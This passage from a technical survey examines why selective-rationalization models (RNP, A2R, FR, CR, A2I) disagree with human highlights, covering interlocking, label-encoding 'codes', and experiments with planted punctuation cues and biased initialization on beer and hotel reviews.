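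Codes are different, because even a perfect predictor can't follow two opposite conventions at once. If a comma means "positive" under one code and "negative" under the other, either code can work perfectly alone, but when the extractor mixes them evenly, the comma carries no information about the label. So whichever convention appears first is hard to replace.

Interlocking doesn't explain every case where an extractor misses better evidence. On MultiRC, the predictor that Carton and colleagues trained without highlights predicted better from the human highlights than from the extractor's own selection, so the predictor wasn't what kept the extractor from choosing better evidence.

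A2R addresses this by training the extractor through an attention-based predictor, which receives some input from every sentence and so keeps learning about sentences that the extractor currently ranks low. Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that this predictor's loss is convex under certain conditions, so it then has no local minimum worse than the global one.

They concede that some of these conditions may be impossible to verify, so they also prove convexity for a predictor powerful enough to reach the lowest possible loss. But such a predictor could recover the whole text from any weights above zero, so its loss would be the same whichever sentence had the largest weight. This removes the trap, but it also means that the predictor's loss would not favor the evidence. Any pressure to select the evidence would have to come from the term that makes A2R's two predictors agree, or from the limits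 of a real predictor.

### When disagreement is useful

An extractor that disagrees with people may still correctly show what the model relied on. If a classifier judges smell from comments about taste, selecting the taste sentence reveals a flaw that selecting the smell sentence would hide. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that agreement with people should not be a goal, because users want to understand how the model reached its decision, and a model designed to look convincing may mislead them when it is wrong.

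They illustrate the danger with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the extractor has learned to imitate human highlights, and it classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. It could select "disappointed", which people would accept as evidence. The predictor would reach the same wrong answer and the overlap score could be perfect, but the reader would not learn that "Iran" determined the decision.

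This defence of disagreement works well for redundancy and spurious cues, where the selected text contains the information behind the prediction. It doesn't work for a code, because the reader can't tell from a selected comma why the extractor chose it. With interlocking, the selection may show what this model relies on, but a different starting point could have produced a model that relies on something else.

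Jacovi and Goldberg propose reordering the steps so that a predictor first classifies the full text, a selector then chooses supporting words, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selection can't influence the original decision, so it can't pass on a hidden label. But the decision may also depend on words outside the selection, and many different selections could pass the check. If three equally long sentences are each enough to determine the label, any one of them passes, but its token F1 against highlights covering all three is only 0.5.

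## Experiments with planted cues and biased starting points

On ordinary reviews, any of the mechanisms in the previous section could cause a low overlap score. Researchers have therefore also introduced a known cause, by planting a cue in the reviews or starting training from a bad selection, and measured how far agreement falls.

### A punctuation mark in the first sentence

In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues created the *Beer-Biased* test by putting a comma or a full stop before the first sentence of each beer review. With probability α, a positive review gets a comma and a negative review gets a full stop. Otherwise, each review gets the other mark. At α = 0.8, the mark alone predicts 80% of the labels.

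RNP and A2R both select whole sentences here, so an extractor that selects the mark selects the entire first sentence. That sentence is usually about appearance. It contains human highlights for smell in only 0.5% of test reviews and for palate in 0.2%, so an extractor that always selects it has an F1 close to zero on both aspects.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues kept α below the accuracy a model can reach from the real evidence. At α = 0.8, the mark carries 0.28 bits of information about a balanced label, while evidence that gives 85% accuracy carries 0.39 bits. All figures in the table are percentages.

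| Aspect and α | RNP: accuracy | RNP: F1 | RNP: first sentence selected | A2R: accuracy | A2R: F1 | A2R: first sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 0.7 | 84.7 | 63.4 | 12.6 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| Smell, 0.75 | 84.4 | 52.3 | 25.3 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| Smell, 0.8 | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| Palate, 0.7 | 83.9 | 47.3 | 24.3 | 83.5 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Palate, 0.75 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
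| Palate, 0.8 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

RNP collapsed on smell at α = 0.8 and on palate at α = 0.75. On unmodified reviews, it had 84.2% accuracy and 65.9% F1 on smell. The strongest cue eliminated nearly all the agreement with human highlights but reduced accuracy by less than one point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

In the three settings where RNP collapses onto the first sentence, A2R mostly selects sentences other than the first and is 1.6 to 2.8 points more accurate. The first sentence was therefore probably still the worse choice, which fits the account of interlocking. But at α = 0.8, A2R also selects the first sentence in about 30% of reviews, and its F1 on smell is 17 points lower than on unmodified reviews.

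### Removing the cue before testing

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, *Beer-Spurious*, with α set to 0.8. They planted the marks in the training and validation reviews but left the 200 test reviews for each aspect unchanged. Both parts of each model use BERT, and the extractor selects 10% of the tokens, or about nine in an average review.

The table gives percentages averaged over five random seeds. Brackets show F1 without planted marks. The share of planted marks selected comes from the validation reviews, and the other figures from the test reviews. INVRAT, Chang and colleagues' 2020 method, compares subsets of the data.

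| Method | Smell: accuracy | Smell: F1 | Smell: marks selected | Palate: accuracy | Palate: F1 | Palate: marks selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 79.0 | 18.4 (27.6) | 97.4 | 72.0 | 18.6 (22.8) | 55.7 |
| Information bottleneck | 80.2 | 20.1 (30.1) | 97.6 | 75.2 | 21.6 (23.6) | 23.2 |
| A2R | 82.0 | 26.8 (29.8) | 60.7 | 73.5 | 22.0 (25.4) | 39.7 |
| FR | 84.5 | 27.0 (28.0) | 41.2 | 76.2 | 21.7 (22.4) | 11.6 |
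| INVRAT | 84.0 | 27.9 (28.3) | 40.3 | 76.5 | 22.5 (23.8) | 7.2 |
| CR | 85.0 | 37.8 (39.0) | 37.9 | 73.0 | 23.8 (26.5) | 3.0 |

RNP's F1 on smell fell by nine points, even though the test reviews don't contain the mark and selecting it would use only one of the nine tokens. Training with the mark must have made the rest of the selection worse, perhaps because the mark had already reduced the prediction loss and left less training signal for finding the evidence.

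Agreement falls much less than in Beer-Biased, but it was also lower to begin with. Even without the marks, RNP's F1 on smell was about the same as the score for selecting the whole review. The more vulnerable aspect also differs between the two tests. In Beer-Biased, RNP collapsed at a weaker cue on palate, but in Beer-Spurious it selected far more of the marks on smell.

CR adds a causal term to the information bottleneck's objective, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that term. On smell, CR leads by 17.7 F1 points with the planted cue and by 8.9 without it, so about half of its lead does not depend on the cue.

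The ranking also depends on tuning. With a lower learning rate, FR's F1 on smell rose from 27.0% to 42.7%, above CR's, while its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 65.3%. On palate, halving the number of training passes raised FR's F1 from 21.7% to 32.6% and left accuracy unchanged. Choosing FR's smell settings by accuracy would therefore have selected the version that agreed least with the human highlights.

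### A predictor trained on the wrong sentence

Interlocking can also occur without a planted cue. In a second test, Yu, Zhang and colleagues left the reviews unchanged and trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. They then added an untrained extractor and trained both together. In 2022, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with FR and took the figures for the other two models from the earlier paper. Each cell gives accuracy / F1 in percent.

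| Aspect and passes on the first sentence | RNP | A2R | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 | 82.6 / 61.5 | 84.5 / 69.2 | 87.1 / 72.8 |
| Smell, 15 | 80.4 / 49.3 | 81.8 / 51.7 | 86.7 / 69.6 |
| Smell, 20 | 76.8 / 11.0 | 80.0 / 46.3 | 85.5 / 70.6 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 / 5.5 | 82.8 / 45.5 | 75.8 / 57.7 |
| Palate, 15 | 77.1 / 1.3 | 80.9 / 27.7 | 81.7 / 54.5 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 / 0.6 | 76.7 / 0.6 | 83.1 / 52.9 |

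RNP's low accuracy is some warning this time, because the first sentence contains no planted mark and predicts the label poorly. After 20 passes, RNP is 75.6% accurate on palate, which may be no better than always answering "positive". That answer would be right for about 77% of the palate validation reviews that Liu and colleagues used, though the mix of labels here may differ.

However, accuracy is a poor indicator of F1 when comparing different models. After 10 passes on palate, RNP is more accurate than FR (77.3% against 75.8%), but its F1 is 52 points lower. FR's accuracy on palate also rises by seven points as the skew grows, while its F1 falls by five.

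The comparison favours FR in some ways. FR selects single tokens, and Liu and colleagues calculate F1 from average precision and recall. Under that formula, A2R's F1 on smell after 10 passes would be 74.2%, above FR's 72.8%. FR's extractor also shares its text-reading network with the predictor, so it starts with a network partly trained on first sentences instead of a random one. But these differences are too small to explain FR's lead of more than 50 points on palate after 20 passes.

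A2R's failure in that setting may not be due to interlocking. Yu, Zhang and colleagues removed the term that makes A2R's two predictors agree, so that the extractor learned only from the attention-based predictor, which should in theory prevent interlocking. The model still selected the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews, with an F1 of 2.2%. They suspect that the early training saturated the predictor, leaving its gradients too small to correct the selection. If so, the most extreme skew tests whether a model can recover from an overtrained predictor as well as whether it can escape interlocking.

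### An extractor that starts with a code

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, skewing the extractor. They first trained it to select the first token of a review if the palate label was positive and omit it if the label was negative. A predictor could then infer the label from whether the first token was present, whatever the token was. They stopped this initial training once the extractor's choice matched the label in more than 60%, 65%, 70% or 75% of reviews, then trained the extractor jointly with a new predictor. Each result is accuracy / F1 in percent.

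| Threshold | RNP: match reached | RNP: result | FR: match reached | FR: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 63.1 | 87.2 / 43.9 | 62.2 | 84.0 / 59.6 |
| 65 | 66.6 | 83.9 / 42.7 | 66.3 | 81.5 / 63.4 |
| 70 | 71.3 | 84.1 / 10.8 | 70.8 | 88.3 / 58.1 |
| 75 | 75.5 | 87.6 / 8.8 | 75.6 | 84.8 / 51.0 |

This is the clearest case of agreement falling while accuracy holds steady. From the weakest to the strongest skew, RNP's accuracy rises slightly, from 87.2% to 87.6%, while its F1 against the human highlights falls from 43.9% to 8.8%. A random selection of the same length would score about 13%, so RNP's agreement at the strongest skew is below chance.

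RNP's final accuracy is 12 points higher than the 75.5% that the initial code allowed. Joint training must have added information, either by making the code more reliable or by selecting other useful words outside the highlights. FR keeps most of its agreement with the human highlights, although its F1 varies enough between neighbouring settings that small differences in F1 probably mean little.

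### Correlations that the extractor creates

In the tests so far, researchers deliberately planted the cue or biased the starting point. In a 2025 paper on adversarial cooperative rationalization, Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training can produce a similar problem even when the data contain no misleading correlation.

Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain both a comma and a full stop, so neither mark carries information about the label. An untrained extractor happens to select the full stop from 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, and the comma from the rest. Of the full stops that reach the predictor, 60% come from positive reviews. The predictor learns this weak association, and the extractor can then reduce the loss by selecting the full stop from more positive reviews, which strengthens the association.

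A pattern T is trivial if P(Y | T) = P(Y), so its presence leaves the label probabilities unchanged. But the predictor learns from patterns selected by a particular extractor g, and P(Y | T, g) can differ from P(Y). Liu and colleagues explain this with a causal graph in which arrows lead from both the selected pattern and the label to the extractor, because each training update depends on both. Two independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is known, and the extractor is always known during training.

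A code can therefore arise even in clean data, so removing correlations from the data can't fully solve the problem. In an example that Liu and colleagues call cherry-picked, RNP selected only a full stop from a review and correctly predicted a positive label.

To test the argument, they removed the prediction loss from the extractor's training, so it learned only to select about 10% of the text, in effect at random. They then trained a predictor on these selections. For smell, its training accuracy reached about 95%, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. The full-review predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same selections. They conclude that the random selections contain little real sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned trivial patterns.

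That conclusion has two problems. The 58% probably underestimates the sentiment in the selections, because the full-text predictor wasn't trained on such fragments. The 95% doesn't hold for validation reviews, which suggests that the predictor memorised its training examples. The test does show that a predictor can achieve a low training loss on nearly useless text. This matters because the extractor is trained using that loss, and a misleadingly low loss does little to push it towards better text. But if the selection really is random, it has no systematic relation to the label, so the test doesn't show an extractor creating a correlation that holds for new reviews.

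Liu and colleagues also cite *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2022), in which Zheng, Booth and colleagues argue on philosophical and empirical grounds that degeneration is more complex than earlier work assumed. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper also argues that some of the proposed remedies can't guarantee that degeneration won't occur.

### Attacking the predictor

A2I addresses this by adding a second extractor, the attacker, which searches for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The attack is harder when the predictor relies on real praise, because many negative reviews contain none.

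Training alternates between two steps. One trains the attacker to minimise the cross-entropy between the predictor's output and the wrong label. The other trains the extractor and predictor as usual, but adds a term to the predictor's loss that pushes its output on the attacker's selections towards 50% for each label. The predictor should then stop associating the full stop with either label, so the extractor gains less by selecting it.

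On the three beer aspects, Liu and colleagues found that the attacker succeeded very often against ordinary RNP but only about half the time against RNP trained with A2I. The high rate for ordinary RNP doesn't prove that the predictor relied on punctuation, because the attacker could have selected, for example, praise for the taste in a review with a negative smell rating.

Such mixed reviews also create a risk that the predictor will learn to ignore real evidence. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate where its output should settle. Suppose the extractor selects a phrase from a share P₁ of positive reviews, the attacker selects the same phrase from a share P₂ of negative reviews, and both labels are equally common. The loss is lowest when the predictor gives the phrase a positive probability of

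1 − P₂ / (2(P₁ + P₂))

When P₁ is 0.8 and P₂ is 0.2, this value is 0.9. It never falls below 0.75 if the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so real evidence keeps most of its influence.

However, the same formula applies to a code. If the extractor selects a full stop from every positive review and the attacker selects one from every negative review, the predictor still gives the full stop a positive probability of 0.75, so the attack weakens the code without removing it. The attack helps because real evidence is rarer in reviews with the opposite label, and so keeps a higher probability and a lower loss than the code. The formula also makes the 50% success rate more informative, because if the extractor still used a code that the attacker could copy, the predictor would lean towards the code's label and attacks would usually succeed.

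A2I raised F1 on hotel reviews as well as on beer reviews. RNP's F1 rose from 47.1% to 51.7% for location, from 33.5% to 47.1% for service and from 31.6% to 36.4% for cleanliness. Its accuracy for service fell from 97.5% to 97.0% while F1 rose by almost 14 points, so accuracy again did not reflect the improvement. FR's F1 rose less, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested A2I on two graph datasets with known rationales, using five random seeds. F1 rose by 1.4 to 3.6 points, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's F1 without A2I.

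### Rewriting the selected text

Plyler, Green and Chi (2021), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, change the training data but keep the usual objective. Their example is the review "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific." with a positive smell label. An extractor trained in the ordinary way selects "smells great". A language model replaces this with negative text, such as "smells awful", and the new review gets a negative smell label. The praise for the taste now appears once with each label, so it no longer helps to predict the smell label.

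The method needs no human highlights, but it depends on the first extractor selecting the right text. If that extractor selects the taste comment by mistake, the rewritten review keeps "smells great" and gets a negative smell label. The smell comment then becomes less informative about the label, while the taste comment still matches it.

Plyler and colleagues calculate how many such errors the method can tolerate. Suppose comments on smell and taste each match the smell label 75% of the time, and the first extractor makes this error in a random 20% of reviews. In the combined data, smell comments match the label 70% of the time and taste comments 55%. At an error rate of 50%, both match it 62.5% of the time, so smell comments no longer have an advantage.

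They also find that the method tolerates more errors when the misleading text is more informative than the evidence. But they count the method as beneficial whenever the misleading text loses more information than the evidence does, even if the misleading text still predicts the label better. If taste comments match the label 85% of the time and smell comments 75%, a 50% error rate lowers these figures to 67.5% and 62.5%. The gap is narrower, but an ideal extractor would still select the taste comments. The smell comments become the better predictor only if the error rate is below about 42%, a stricter limit than before.

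The limit matters because a first extractor is likely to make many errors when the misleading text predicts the label better than the real evidence does. In the collapsed Beer-Biased settings, RNP selected the wrong sentence in almost every review. If that sentence were rewritten and the label flipped, the real evidence would no longer predict the label, and the misleading text would be as informative as before.

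Plyler and colleagues report that training on the augmented data with the same objective produced better rationales on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and beer reviews from RateBeer. This is evidence that correlations in natural reviews reduce agreement with human highlights, since weakening them improved it. But the augmented data also contain more examples and include machine-written text, which may explain some of the improvement.

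### How much this explains on ordinary reviews

The experiments with planted cues and skewed starting points show that each mechanism is enough to lower agreement, sometimes to almost zero. Because the researchers chose how strong to make each mechanism, we can't tell from these experiments how much of the disagreement on ordinary reviews each one causes. For example, a planted mark has the same form and position in every review, which makes it much easier to learn than scattered praise for another aspect.

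Weaker cues had much less effect. At α = 0.7, RNP's F1 was two or three points lower on smell and about four points lower on palate than on unmodified reviews. A2R's advantage over RNP on palate also shrank from more than 40 points with the stronger cues to seven points without any. Ordinary beer reviews evidently don't cause the complete collapse in RNP that the strongest cues do.

Testing remedies on unmodified data gives a better, though still rough, estimate of the size of the effect. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, RNP had an F1 of 63.7% for smell when it selected 10% of the text, while a perfect selection of that length would score about 78%. A2I raised the score to 66.6%, closing about a fifth of the gap. With 20% selected, A2I raised F1 from 49.8% to 54.5%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the best possible score. The correlations that the extractor creates may account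 for more of the gap than this if A2I removes only some of them, or for less if the extra training helps in other ways.

None of these experiments uses MultiRC or e-SNLI. On MultiRC, an extractor could miss the human evidence even without a planted cue or biased starting point, because its predictor may be unable to combine information from several sentences.
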